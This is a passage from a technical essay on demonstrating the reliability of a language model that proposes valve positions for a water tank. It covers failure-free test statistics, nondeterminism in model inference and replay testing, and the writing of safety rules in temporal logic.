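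Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could extrapolate from a program's improvement as they fixed it. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 fixes, but the expected time to find the 23rd bug alone was 340,000 years. Slow systems are easier to test because each test input represents more operating time. A system with one input a minute, like the tank's model, would need about 1,900 years of testing at ten inputs a second. They thought even that estimate was optimistic, since slower systems usually take longer to process each input and someone must also check the answers.

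Engineers use redundancy to get reliable hardware from unreliable parts, and the same approach can be tried with software by having several teams write the program and letting the versions vote. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the voted system then fails at roughly 10^-8 an hour. If the failures are not independent, Butler and Finelli calculate that the rate could be anywhere between zero and about 10^-2 an hour.

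Testing cannot establish that versions fail independently, either. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would estimate about 3 × 10^-8 system failures an hour. The true rate would be over 300 times higher. Where joint failures are common enough to observe, the evidence is against independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but joint failures were so much more frequent than chance would predict that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% level.

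Programs written by separate teams can fail together, partly because people make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, add that some inputs are harder than others, which makes joint failures more likely even if the teams have nothing in common. Suppose two models each get one decision in a thousand wrong. If every decision is equally hard, both are wrong together once in a million. If instead all the errors fall on the hardest 1% of decisions, where each model is wrong one time in ten, both are wrong together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

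An operator's note that reads "tank B job moved, carry on as Tuesday" is hard for any language model to interpret, whoever trained it. Running several copies of one model is worse than running different models, because voting reduces random variation but reinforces any error the copies share. With the scores given earlier, the model has a 64% chance of picking position 3, which is unsafe at 3.8 m. If three copies draw separately and the majority decides, that chance rises to 70%.

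Diversity still helps. Daniels and Tudor cite Les Hatton's 1997 analysis of the Knight and Leveson data, in which a vote among three versions was five to nine times more reliable than one version. That gain is useful, but far smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently.

Littlewood and Strigini ask how long a program that has not yet failed will keep going. In the simplest form of their answer, after t₀ clean hours the chance of another t clean hours is

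(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

where b is whatever the observer already knew, expressed as if it were clean running time. Someone who starts from nothing has b = 0, so a month without a bad decision gives even odds of a bad decision within the next month. The formula also shows why prior knowledge does most of the work at high targets. To have even odds of surviving a million hours after testing for only 1,000, the observer needs a b of 999,000 hours. The test has contributed a thousandth of the confidence.

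A good development record supplies little of that prior knowledge. If a method has produced an adequate system in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the eleventh system still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. They propose designing the software's surroundings so that less depends on it. They cite British nuclear industry guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed.

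### Modest targets and other evidence

These arguments concern extreme targets, but people have often read them as ruling out counting software failures at all. In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit of 10^-4 or 10^-5. They meant that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can carry out. They still thought that combining different kinds of evidence allows stronger claims, though often not strong enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

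Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that even rough reliability estimates are useful. An engineer who assigns software an implausibly low failure rate in a risk calculation will spend the budget on improving a valve when the software may be the weaker part. An estimate correct to within a factor of ten is enough to prevent this mistake. His team's test rig ran 320 cases a second on each processor core, so one core could complete in four hours the 4.6 million tests needed to demonstrate a failure probability of one in a million at 99% confidence. He concedes that the approach does not suit every program and that testing a real-time system for millions of hours is barely plausible. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, a chapter on the same statistics, reports that such methods have been used successfully to assess the protection systems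 of British nuclear plants.

Daniels and Tudor reject most of this. They argue that a program's chance of failing is rarely the same from one run to the next, so the formula does not apply. Their examples include a program with a counter that overflows on the 65,536th run, after 65,535 runs without failure, and a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, the second program would have run for 35,040 hours without failing, then failed on 29 February 2020. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that these examples violate the conditions for using the formula.

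Ladkin is right about the mathematics, but the examples are still a fair warning, because the owner of the leap-year program could not tell from the log that a condition had failed. As an alternative, Daniels and Tudor prefer getting the requirements right and proving that the code meets them. They note that in nearly 30 years no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to the aviation standard DO-178B failed to implement its requirements. But engineers could trace and review the design of that software line by line. Its record therefore gives little reassurance about a language model, for which counting failures is one of the few kinds of evidence available.

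### Trials that match the plant

Ladkin and Littlewood list four conditions that must hold before a record without failures is evidence of reliability. The program must behave as if it starts afresh each time, its probability of failure must stay constant, future inputs must follow the same distribution as those in the record, and someone must detect every failure.

The formula can still be used when the tank's model draws its answers at random, although Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions strictly require a deterministic program. The formula needs only a constant overall probability of failure per decision. If the inputs come from a fixed distribution and each draw is independent, that probability is the model's error rate averaged over the inputs. Memory is a bigger problem than randomness. A model that keeps a running conversation has a different history in its context each minute, and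 a note from Monday can affect a decision on Friday. The owner can avoid this by clearing the context every minute and supplying only the current reading and the notes in force.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the future distribution of inputs must be identical to the recorded one, and "not merely similar". They describe software with a maintenance mode that one rare combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's records don't contain that combination, but the new site occasionally produces it, and the software fails there despite a long history without failures. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite positioning, but it stopped working properly soon after the assessors switched on a jammer.

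Much of a clean test record at the tank may provide no evidence of reliability, because no position the model can choose leads to an overflow when the water is at or below 3.5 m. Suppose the water stands above 3.5 m for 2% of the time. Then a test of 2,995 decisions contains only about 60 that could have gone wrong, and 60 clean decisions show only that the model fails on fewer than one in twenty of them. The overall limit of 0.001 is still correct, since it is 2% of 5%. But if a wet season keeps the water above 3.5 m for 20% of the time, the same evidence supports a limit of only 0.01, because the hard cases are ten times as common, even though the model handles them no worse than before.

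Successive minutes also resemble each other. Two days of decisions might depend on only four or five notes from operators, and 600 decisions made under the same note are far from 600 independent trials. If the model misreads a kind of note that someone writes once a quarter, a two-day test has about a 2% chance of including one. Minutes sampled at random from a full year of readings and notes would be far better evidence than the same number of consecutive minutes.

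Simulation makes it practical to test large numbers of decisions. If each decision takes a second and 100 copies of the model run in parallel, 1.57 million decisions take under four and a half hours. But the test needs 1.57 million realistic situations, including notes written by tired people who use their own abbreviations. If another language model writes the notes, the test covers only the kinds of notes that model tends to write. Honest notes also don't represent an attack, because an attacker will look for a wording that causes a failure and then use it every time.

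### Judging each answer

The formula requires a count of failures, so there must be a way to recognise them. This is easy for the tank's 4.0 m rule, because a few additions show whether a position is safe at a given level. The check must be applied to the model's proposals rather than to whether the tank overflows. Position 4 at 3.6 m does no harm if customers happen to be drawing water heavily, so that unsafe decision would pass as a success if failures were judged by overflows alone.

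Other parts of the job are harder to mark. Did the model allow properly for the dry weekend in the notes? A person would need to read each case, which rules out a million of them, so the tester may turn to a second language model as judge. If the judge misses a fraction m of all failures, a clean record of n decisions supports only

p < 3 / (n(1 − m))

A judge that misses half of the model's failures doubles the limit, and one that misses nine in ten multiplies it by ten. This assumes that the tester knows m, the fraction missed, and that the judge's errors are independent of the model's. If both misread the same kind of note, the judge will approve the model's wrong decisions, and a longer test will not reveal them.

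Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point in 2011, writing that as computers made very large tests easier to run, doubts about the test equipment and how the results were judged became more important than the number of trials. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that engineers should treat such doubt formally, since they can rarely be certain that a claim about reliability is true. For example, suppose the tank's owner sees a one in twenty chance that the test rig was faulty and its results meaningless. A cautious estimate has to allow that the model always fails in that case, so the estimated failure probability stays near 0.05 whether the test records a thousand decisions without a failure or a billion.

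### Updates and new prompts

A failure-free record applies only to the version of the program that produced it. Daniels and Tudor write that any change to the software resets this record, unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data. This is because a change can do unlimited damage. Littlewood and Strigini observed that even a fix for a known fault may introduce a worse one, and that the only apparent way to become confident that it has not is to run the program for a long time without seeing such a failure.

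Suppose the supplier of the tank's model replaces it every three months. Each version makes about 131,000 decisions in that time. If none of them is bad, this shows that the version makes fewer than 12 bad decisions a year. The count restarts when the next version arrives, so live operation can never show that the rate is below one a year, however many years the plant runs without trouble.

A silent update is worse, because the owner keeps counting decisions made by the old model. Suppose the supplier runs the model in its own data centre and changes it on day 80 of the 91 without telling the owner. The log still contains 131,000 clean decisions, but only those from the last 11 days come from the model now in use. They support a limit of about 100 bad decisions a year, while the owner believes the limit is 12. To rule this out, the owner has to control the weights, usually by running a fixed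 copy on site, or have a contract that requires the supplier to announce every change in advance. The same controls have to cover the surrounding software, because a new sampling setting changes the probabilities just as new weights would.

Standing instructions are part of the program too. If an engineer adds the line "keep the tank fuller before weekends", it becomes part of the calculation of every later score, including those on a Tuesday at 3.8 m. Nobody can show which outputs the new line leaves unchanged, so the whole test record is in doubt. The same is true of a line added to correct a failure. The operators' daily notes, by contrast, are inputs, and the existing test evidence covers them as long as they resemble the notes in the test.

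Starting again need not take three years, because the owner can store every reading and note and run the new version on them before it goes live. This is a form of regression testing, and Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3* lists requirements on it among the additions to the software part of the standard. Engineers should hold back some stored cases while they adjust the prompt, so that they don't fit the prompt to the test. The stored water levels also resulted from the old model's decisions. A version that brings the water higher would reach situations that the log does not contain, so engineers also have to run the new version against a simulated tank whose level responds to its decisions.

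The owner could also send a hosted model the same stored cases every morning to detect unannounced updates. If the model samples its answers, a single comparison is weak evidence either way. With the probabilities in the table of scores, two draws from an unchanged model disagree 53% of the time.

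## Making the model's output repeatable

Switching off the random draw removes most of the variation in a language model's output but not all, because the scores can change between runs of the same model on the same input.

### Random sampling

The software controls the random draw with a setting called temperature, T, which divides every score before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

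The probability that the tank's model outputs position 4 falls from 0.234 at temperature T = 1 to 0.117 at T = 0.5 and about 0.00005 at T = 0.1. The formula divides by T, so it is undefined at T = 0. Software set to "temperature zero" instead takes the top-scoring token, which is known as greedy decoding.

An engineer who wants to keep sampling can fix the seed instead. Software generates random numbers with a formula, and the same starting value, or seed, always produces the same sequence. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), an overview of randomness in AI agents, points out that fixing the seed controls only the sampling and doesn't remove the numerical causes of variation. In the tank's table, a random number between 0.130 and 0.766 selects position 3 and a higher one selects position 4. If the seed produces a number very close to 0.766, a tiny change in the scores can still change the valve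 position.

### Rounding and near-ties

Each score comes from sums of thousands of products, and a computer rounds as it adds. BF16, a 16-bit number format widely used for language models, can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give three numbers whose sum in this format depends on the order of addition:

(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1.0 = 0.0043 + 1.0 → 1.0078

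(0.0016 + 1.0) + 0.0027 → 1.0 + 0.0027 → 1.0

In the first line, the two small numbers add up to more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the result rounds up. In the second, the small numbers are added to 1.0 one at a time, and each sum rounds back to 1.0.

Suppose this sum is the score of valve position 4, and position 3 scores exactly 1.0. Of the two, only position 3 is safe at 3.6 m. In the first order, position 4 scores higher, so the software picks it. In the second, the two positions tie, and software that breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered position picks position 3.

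In the tank's table, position 3 leads by a whole point, so rounding is very unlikely to change the choice. But as the water rises, a sensible model has to switch from position 4 to position 3, and then to position 2. Near each switch the top two scores are likely to be close enough that rounding could change the choice, and these are also the water levels where the choice matters for safety.

### Server load and cached prompts

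Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He and published in September 2025, argues that the order of addition usually changes because of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor (GPU), called kernels, split long sums differently for small and large batches to keep all the GPU's cores busy. When other customers send more requests, the batch grows, and one customer's scores change slightly. A common explanation is that many cores add at once and the first to finish goes first, but the paper argues that this is not the main cause in language models. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results every time.

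He tested this by giving a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where Feynman's birthplace begins, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". A short test can easily miss a split like that, because if token 103 had been a valve position, ten runs would have had a 92% chance of all agreeing.

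Batch-invariant kernels solve this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to split the work the same way for every batch size, which reduced speed by about 20%. With batch-invariant kernels throughout, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the ordinary software, 55 seconds on the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after one kernel was improved.

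vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, now have deterministic modes. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested these modes against a strict definition. If the model and its deployment stay fixed, two requests with the same prompt and sampler state must receive scores that match to the last bit, however the server processes them. Besides the batch, they varied how the server divided long prompts, whether it computed a score while reading text or while generating it, and whether it reused earlier work. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode passed all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, every deterministic mode they tried failed some comparisons of every kind. An engineer therefore has to test such a mode on the model that the plant will use.

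Qin and colleagues also built their own engine, which passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. A machine-checked proof shows that its scheduling and caching cannot change the scores, as long as the compiler and the GPU work as assumed. The engine is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to controlled sizes so that the fast kernels always add in the same order, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant methods.

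The tank needs only one proposal a minute, so throughput hardly matters, and a dedicated machine can handle one request at a time, which keeps the batch size at one. The output can still vary if the server reuses earlier work. Most serving software stores the intermediate results for a repeated opening, and the tank's prompt opens with the same standing instructions every minute.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect of this reuse at temperature zero, with one request at a time. In each of 80 episodes, a model used software tools to carry out a task in several steps. With reuse switched off, a second run reproduced all 277,280 tokens and their probabilities across ten combinations of model, number format and serving software. With reuse switched on, between 36% and 91% of episodes took a different course from the run without it. Compressing the weights increased this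 share, which for one model rose from 37.4% with 16-bit weights to 82.5% with 4-bit weights.

The output became repeatable again when the experimenters restored the cache to the same state before each run. An engineer can do the same or, more simply, turn off cache reuse. Resets need to be checked, because one server's erase command returned a success message but left the cache's contents in place.

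### Number formats and hardware

FP16 is another 16-bit format. It keeps more digits than BF16 but covers a narrower range of values, and the serving software's default may determine which of the two a model uses. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models in both formats on the same hardware. Each format reproduced its own output exactly, but the two formats produced different text for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the task.

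They also state exactly when a change of format changes the token. If token a leads in one format, token b overtakes it in the other when

(change in b's score) − (change in a's score) > a's lead over b

Suppose position 3 scores 0.02 higher than position 4 in one number format. If the other format lowers position 3's score by 0.01 and raises position 4's by 0.015, the gap shifts by 0.025 and position 4 wins. In the main test model, scores typically differed by about 0.026 between the two formats. On a set of maths problems, the outputs diverged for 59 of 100 prompts, and in 30 of those the two leading tokens were exactly tied in BF16. Digits were eight times as common among the changed tokens as their overall frequency would suggest, which matters when a model's output is a valve position or a set point.

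Du and colleagues tried a partial repair. When the top two scores are within 0.001 of each other, which happens at about 1% of steps, the software recomputes the last layer of the network in FP32, a 32-bit format. On the maths problems, this raised the share of identical outputs from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the response time. In four other models, the gain was 36 percentage points for one, 3 for another and zero for the other two. There was no gain when the server handled eight requests at once, and a gain of only one point when every layer used an 8-bit format. Recomputing at every step worked less well than doing so only at near-ties, because it changed tokens on which the two formats had already agreed. For exact replay, Du and colleagues advise fixing the whole numerical configuration instead of relying on the repair.

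Hardware can also change a model's output. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. For one reasoning model on a maths benchmark, more than 90% of the problems produced different text in at least one set-up when the model ran in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. In one example, the word "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one set-up, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Accumulated rounding errors had lowered the probability of "know" by three percentage points, so rounding can change which word the model picks even when one word leads by several points. On a harder set of 30 problems, the same model's accuracy varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points.

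Running everything in FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues store the weights in 16 bits and do the arithmetic in 32. Fewer than 3.4% of problems then diverged, and the model needed 34% less memory than in full FP32.

A plant that replaces a failed GPU with a different type has therefore changed the program, as it would by installing new weights. Upgrading the serving software or its compiler also changes the program. Even the proof for Qin and colleagues' engine does not carry over from one compiler or hardware platform to another.

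### Hosted models

An owner who rents a model from a provider controls very little of this. OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023 but described it as a best effort. OpenAI also returned a fingerprint of the server's configuration, which it expected to change a few times a year. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that responses can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match. According to a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, the setting is now deprecated in one of the company's interfaces and missing from that interface's successor. Anthropic rejects any request to Claude Opus 5 that changes the temperature from its default, so a customer cannot set it to zero.

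Model names also affect repeatability. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists "gpt-5.6" as an alias for "gpt-5.6-sol", and a provider can later point an alias at a different model. Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5 a fixed name, but the model reasons before answering by default and Claude Opus 4.8 did not, so a customer who switches from 4.8 and changes nothing else will still get different default behaviour. An owner who needs exact replay currently has to run a model with downloadable weights on hardware the plant controls.

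### A replay test

For the tank, the procedure could run as follows.

1. Install a fixed copy of the model on a dedicated machine. Record a checksum of the weights, the number format, the type and number of GPUs, and the versions of the driver, compiler and serving software.
2. Set the temperature to zero, or log the seed for every draw. Process one request at a time or use batch-invariant kernels, and switch off the reuse of earlier prompts.
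3. Each minute, log the exact input after the software has added its instructions and formatting. Log the output tokens, the scores of the leading tokens and the valve position that the PLC received.
4. Replay the logged inputs in a different order, after a restart and on any spare machine. If the machine serves other users, replay them under heavy load too.
5. Compare the scores bit by bit, then the text, then the valve positions.

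The scores come first because they can differ long before any token changes, which gives early warning of a fault in the set-up. The text and the commands need separate comparisons because neither reliably predicts whether the other has changed. In one of Du and colleagues' tests, switching between BF16 and FP16 left only 26.2% of a model's answers to programming problems identical as text, yet 97.6% had the same outcome when the experimenters ran the code. On maths problems, the same model switched between a right and a wrong answer on 19% of prompts, although its overall accuracy only went from 27% to 28%. At the tank, rewording an explanation is harmless if the valve position stays the same, but changing a single digit may cause harm.

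The number of inputs replayed limits how low a mismatch rate the owner can claim. A month's log holds 43,200 inputs. If all of them replay exactly and the month was typical, the owner can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one input in 14,400 would fail to match, which still allows about 36 mismatches a year.

### Uses and limits

Replay is most valuable after an incident. An investigator can rerun the minute before an overflow and change one thing at a time, for example by deleting an operator's note, to see whether the proposal changes. If the model sampled without a logged seed, each comparison would take many runs. Repeatability also makes regression tests more precise, because any change in output after an update must come from the update. An auditor with the same configuration can check that the log came from the model the owner says produced it.

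Making a model's output repeatable does not make its proposals correct. Kanagawa's March 2026 preprint, *Deterministic Compliance Failures in Large Language Models*, describes giving six models the written rules of a fuzzy controller, one that works with graded categories such as "slightly high", and asking them to apply the rules step by step. Five made mistakes, and the sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, handled every case correctly. Kanagawa sorted nine failures into seven kinds, including misread tables and ignored stopping rules, and concluded that they were not random. The test was small, but better kernels would not fix such errors.

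Repeatability also applies only to identical inputs, and a plant's inputs seldom repeat exactly. A model that always proposes position 3 at 3.60 m may propose position 4 at 3.61 m, or when an operator writes "quiet weekend" instead of "weekend will be quiet". In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording by rephrasing test questions without changing the correct answers. At temperature zero, one Claude model kept only 79% to 82% of its original accuracy across four language tasks.

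### The case against forced determinism

Joshi and colleagues believe that exact repeatability is the wrong goal for most uses of language models. They argue that a model defines a probability distribution, and that reducing it to one fixed answer hides how uncertain the model was. A safety test at temperature zero follows a single path, so it can miss dangerous outputs that the model would produce only occasionally. If responses are fixed, an attacker's wording that works once will also work every time. They prefer a stable distribution of outputs, or a stable meaning, to identical bits, but they accept exact repeatability for debugging and regression tests.

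A comparison of 17 models supports this. For almost every model and task, the majority answer from ten random samples held up better under rewording than the single answer at temperature zero. The Claude model, for example, kept 85% to 91% of its accuracy.

Safety tests run at temperature zero can miss dangerous proposals. With the tank's scores, such a test would never produce position 4, but a slightly different note could raise its score above position 3's. Testers should also sample each case many times at a higher temperature, away from the plant, and investigate any dangerous proposal, even if the live system would not have made it.

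The comparison across models is weaker evidence, because the sampling method gets ten attempts and the greedy method gets one. Voting among samples can help when a model writes out its reasoning first, since the reasoning may vary between samples. When the output is a single token, a vote among enough samples picks the top-scoring token, as temperature zero does.

Randomness is also a poor defence against attackers. Suppose a malicious note makes the tank's model choose a dangerous position one time in a hundred. The model reads the note every minute, so it has a 95% chance of choosing a dangerous position at least once within five hours.

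An owner can make the output repeatable and still see how uncertain the model was. Ten samples drawn with logged seeds will repeat exactly if the model's scores do, and even at temperature zero the log can record how close the alternatives were. The PLC could then apply a fixed rule, such as taking the lower of the two highest-scoring valve positions when their scores are within 0.5 of each other. This would catch some of the choices the model was unsure about, but not those where it was confidently wrong.

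## Writing safety rules in a formal language

An exact replay shows what the model proposed, but judging the proposal requires an unambiguous rule. "Don't let the tank overflow" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify a level or a time period. Safety rules can instead be written in a temporal logic, a formal language for stating what may happen over time. A program can then check the rule against a recorded or predicted run of the plant.

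### From a sentence to a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli applied to programs in 1977, treats a system's run as a sequence of steps. Propositions such as "the pump is on" are true or false at each step. G p means p is true at every step from now on, and F p means p is true now or at some later step. X p means p is true at the next step, and p U q means p stays true until q becomes true.

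LTL has no clock and no measured quantities. The formula "F pump_on" requires the pump to start eventually, so no finite log can show that the plant has broken it. Industrial requirements may instead set a deadline, such as a response within five seconds. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports finding such deadlines while compiling a test set of 112 requirements.

In signal temporal logic (STL), basic statements compare a measured signal with a number, and temporal operators have time bounds. Each formula also has a robustness score, which measures by how much a run meets or breaks the rule.

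| Formula | True when | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| level ≤ 4.0 | The level is now at most 4.0 m | 4.0 − level |
| not A | A is false | Minus the robustness of A |
| A and B | Both are true | The smaller of the two |
| A or B | At least one is true | The larger of the two |
| if A then B | A is false or B is true | The larger of minus A's robustness and B's |
| G[a,b] A (always) | A is true at every moment between a and b from now | The lowest value A's robustness takes in that window |
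| F[a,b] A (eventually) | A is true at some moment in the window | The highest value it takes |
| A U[a,b] B (until) | B is true at some moment in the window, and A is true from now until then | For each possible moment, the smaller of B's robustness then and A's lowest value so far; the score is the largest of these |

The tank's rule is G (level ≤ 4.0), and its time window has no end. Suppose the level goes from 3.75 to 3.85 to 3.90 m and stays there. The margins below 4.0 m are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, and the robustness is the smallest, 0.10. The level sensor could therefore have been wrong by up to 10 cm at any point without hiding an overflow. The path from the first section, 3.60, 3.80, 3.95 and 4.05 m, has a robustness of −0.05.

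The robustness score depends only on the worst moment, so ten seconds at 4.05 m gives the same score as ten hours. It also depends on units when a rule combines different quantities. For "level ≤ 4.0 and temperature ≤ 60", the score is the smaller of two margins, one in metres and one in degrees. Switching from metres to millimetres can change which margin is smaller, but it doesn't change the sign of the score, which shows whether the rule was met.

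Operators can also contain other operators. The formula G (if level > 3.8 then F[0,3] (valve = 0)) means that whenever the level is above 3.8 m, the valve must be shut at some moment within the next three minutes.

Papers define "until" slightly differently. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) defines "A until B" so that A must still be true at the moment B becomes true. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires A only up to but not including that moment. Under the rule "keep the valve shut until the operator approves", a valve that opens at the instant of approval violates the first definition but not the second. An engineer who moves formulas between tools should check which definition each tool uses.

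### The tank's recoverable states

G (level ≤ 4.0) is enough to judge a finished run, but the PLC has to judge a valve position before the water has moved. The valve closes by only one position a minute, so choosing position k commits the tank to at least a minute at k, another at k − 1, and so on down to 1. With the outlet shut, the total rise is

0.05 × (k + (k − 1) + … + 1) = 0.025k(k + 1) metres

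The choice is safe if the level plus this rise is at most 4.0 m. At 3.75 m, the five positions compare as follows.

| Position | Level after one minute | Highest level if the valve then closes as fast as possible | Safe at 3.75 m? | Highest level at which the position is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 m | 3.75 m | Yes | 4.00 m |
| 1 | 3.80 m | 3.80 m | Yes | 3.95 m |
| 2 | 3.85 m | 3.90 m | Yes | 3.85 m |
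| 3 | 3.90 m | 4.05 m | No | 3.70 m |
| 4 | 3.95 m | 4.25 m | No | 3.50 m |

From 3.75 m, positions 3 and 4 look safe a minute later, at 3.90 and 3.95 m, but by then the valve can no longer close in time. A state is recoverable if some available sequence of actions from it still keeps the rule. Positions 1 and 2 lead to recoverable states, unlike positions 3 and 4.

The state includes the valve's position as well as the level. If the valve has just spent a minute at position j, the lowest it can go next is j − 1, so the state is recoverable when level + 0.025j(j − 1) ≤ 4.0. From any recoverable state, closing the valve by one position leads to another recoverable state, and at position 0 the valve can stay shut. The PLC therefore always has at least one safe choice. The tank never overflows if the PLC makes only safe choices, the sensor is accurate and the valve closes on schedule. This holds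 even when the outlet is open, because an open outlet only lowers the level.

The engineer can now replace a rule about the future with one that needs only present values:

G (level + 0.025k(k + 1) ≤ 4.0)

Here k must be the position the valve will actually take. If the valve stands at 4 and the model proposes 0, the valve moves only to 3, so k is 3. A check that used 0 would accept a state from which the system can no longer avoid breaking the safety rule. With the right k, the same inequality can be used to remove tokens from the model's choices, check a program before it runs or filter live commands.

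Few machines are simple enough for this algebra. Yüksel and Aksaray's method simulates what would happen if a robot took each possible action and then followed a backup policy designed only to satisfy the rule. It permits an action if the whole simulated path satisfies the rule. If the rule were "reach a charger within 60 steps", the method would rule out walking away from the charger late in the period. They tested three robot models with two backup policies each, in 200 simulated runs per combination. Every run satisfied the rule, whereas none did without the method. Their proof assumes that the simulated physics matches the robot exactly and that the backup policy can satisfy the rule from the starting state.

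Yüksel and Aksaray also write that looking one step ahead is enough for "always" rules, because a violation shows up in a single step. The tank is a counterexample, since a one-step check at 3.75 m would pass position 3. When the actuator is slow, a one-step check detects the violation too late to prevent it.

### Translation by language models

An engineer can write the tank's rule by hand in a minute, but a whole plant may have hundreds of written requirements, and few of the people who understand them can write temporal logic. Language models can draft the formulas. The usual method is a prompt that lists the operators and available signals, gives a few worked examples and asks for a formula. Ye, Li and colleagues train a small model to call ordinary programs for the arithmetic, such as converting "30 minutes" to 1,800 seconds or 10,000 feet to 3,048 metres.

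Measured accuracy varies widely with the test. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 requirements from seven real software specifications and had six models translate each one five times. The models got between 63% and 83% of their first attempts right, as judged by hand.

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated random formulas, turned them into English with fixed templates, and had language models rephrase the results. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 69% accuracy on the resulting 5,900 pairs. Accuracy fell as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested, but depended much less on the length of the English sentence. The same model scored 48% when the formulas referred to coloured regions that a robot had to visit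 or avoid.

Ye, Li and colleagues tested their own model and Claude Opus 4.7 on translating English into formulas with physical units and nested deadlines. Human judges accepted 53% of each model's translations. An automatic comparison with the reference formulas accepted 26% of Claude's, because it counted harmless differences, such as "rotational_speed" for "rpm", as errors. Scores from papers that use different marking methods are therefore not comparable.

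*Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) reports the highest first-attempt figure, about 89%, from a test of seven models on 500 requirements written by experts. A newer generation of models did no better. Ye and Yin attribute this ceiling to the task itself, because people leave out thresholds and conditions that they would supply at once if asked, and no translator can recover these from the text. Their test set supports this explanation, as 43 of the 500 requirements lack something the formula needs. A translator that never guessed could therefore reach at most 91%.

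Translation errors matter because the later steps are far more reliable. Bayat and colleagues passed their correctly translated robot requirements to conventional software that builds a controller from a formula. The software produced a controller for 97% of the requirements it supported, and every controller satisfied its formula, but it would have enforced a wrong formula just as reliably.

### How translations go wrong

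The most common fault in Newcomb and Ochoa's sample was a formula that left out part of the requirement, which they counted 32 times. For example, one requirement allowed only the person who started a call to talk, while the others could only listen. Many of the formulas written for it covered the speaker or the listeners but not both.

Another 23 formulas could be true while the plant broke the requirement. One requirement permitted manual override except under two named conditions. A model wrote, in effect, "if neither condition holds, override is permitted". This doesn't restrict override when a condition does hold, so a system that always permitted override would pass. Only 17% of the six models' attempts at this requirement were right. The same mistake at the tank would turn "the valve may go to position 4 only if the level is at most 3.5 m" into "if the level is at most 3.5 m, the valve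 may go to position 4", which doesn't prohibit position 4 when the level is above 3.5 m.

A single bracket can change the scope of a rule. Ye, Li and colleagues give the example of an antenna whose pitch must stay under 1.2 degrees during a 120-second manoeuvre and, if it exceeds 0.8 degrees, must fall below 0.5 degrees within 15 seconds. The correct formula is

G[0,120] (pitch < 1.2 and (if pitch > 0.8 then F[0,15] (pitch < 0.5)))

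Their model closed the outer bracket after "pitch < 1.2", so the second half lies outside the "always" and applies only at the starting moment. If the antenna starts at 0.3 degrees, it satisfies that half however it moves later.

Verbs of motion cause a different problem. Of 75 wrong translations by GPT-5.4, 40% used an operator for a sudden change where the requirement described a condition. For example, "If the current surges past 75 amperes" became a rule that applies only at the instant the current crosses 75 amperes. At the tank, a rule triggered by the level rising through 3.8 m would never apply if the water was already at 3.9 m when the monitor started.

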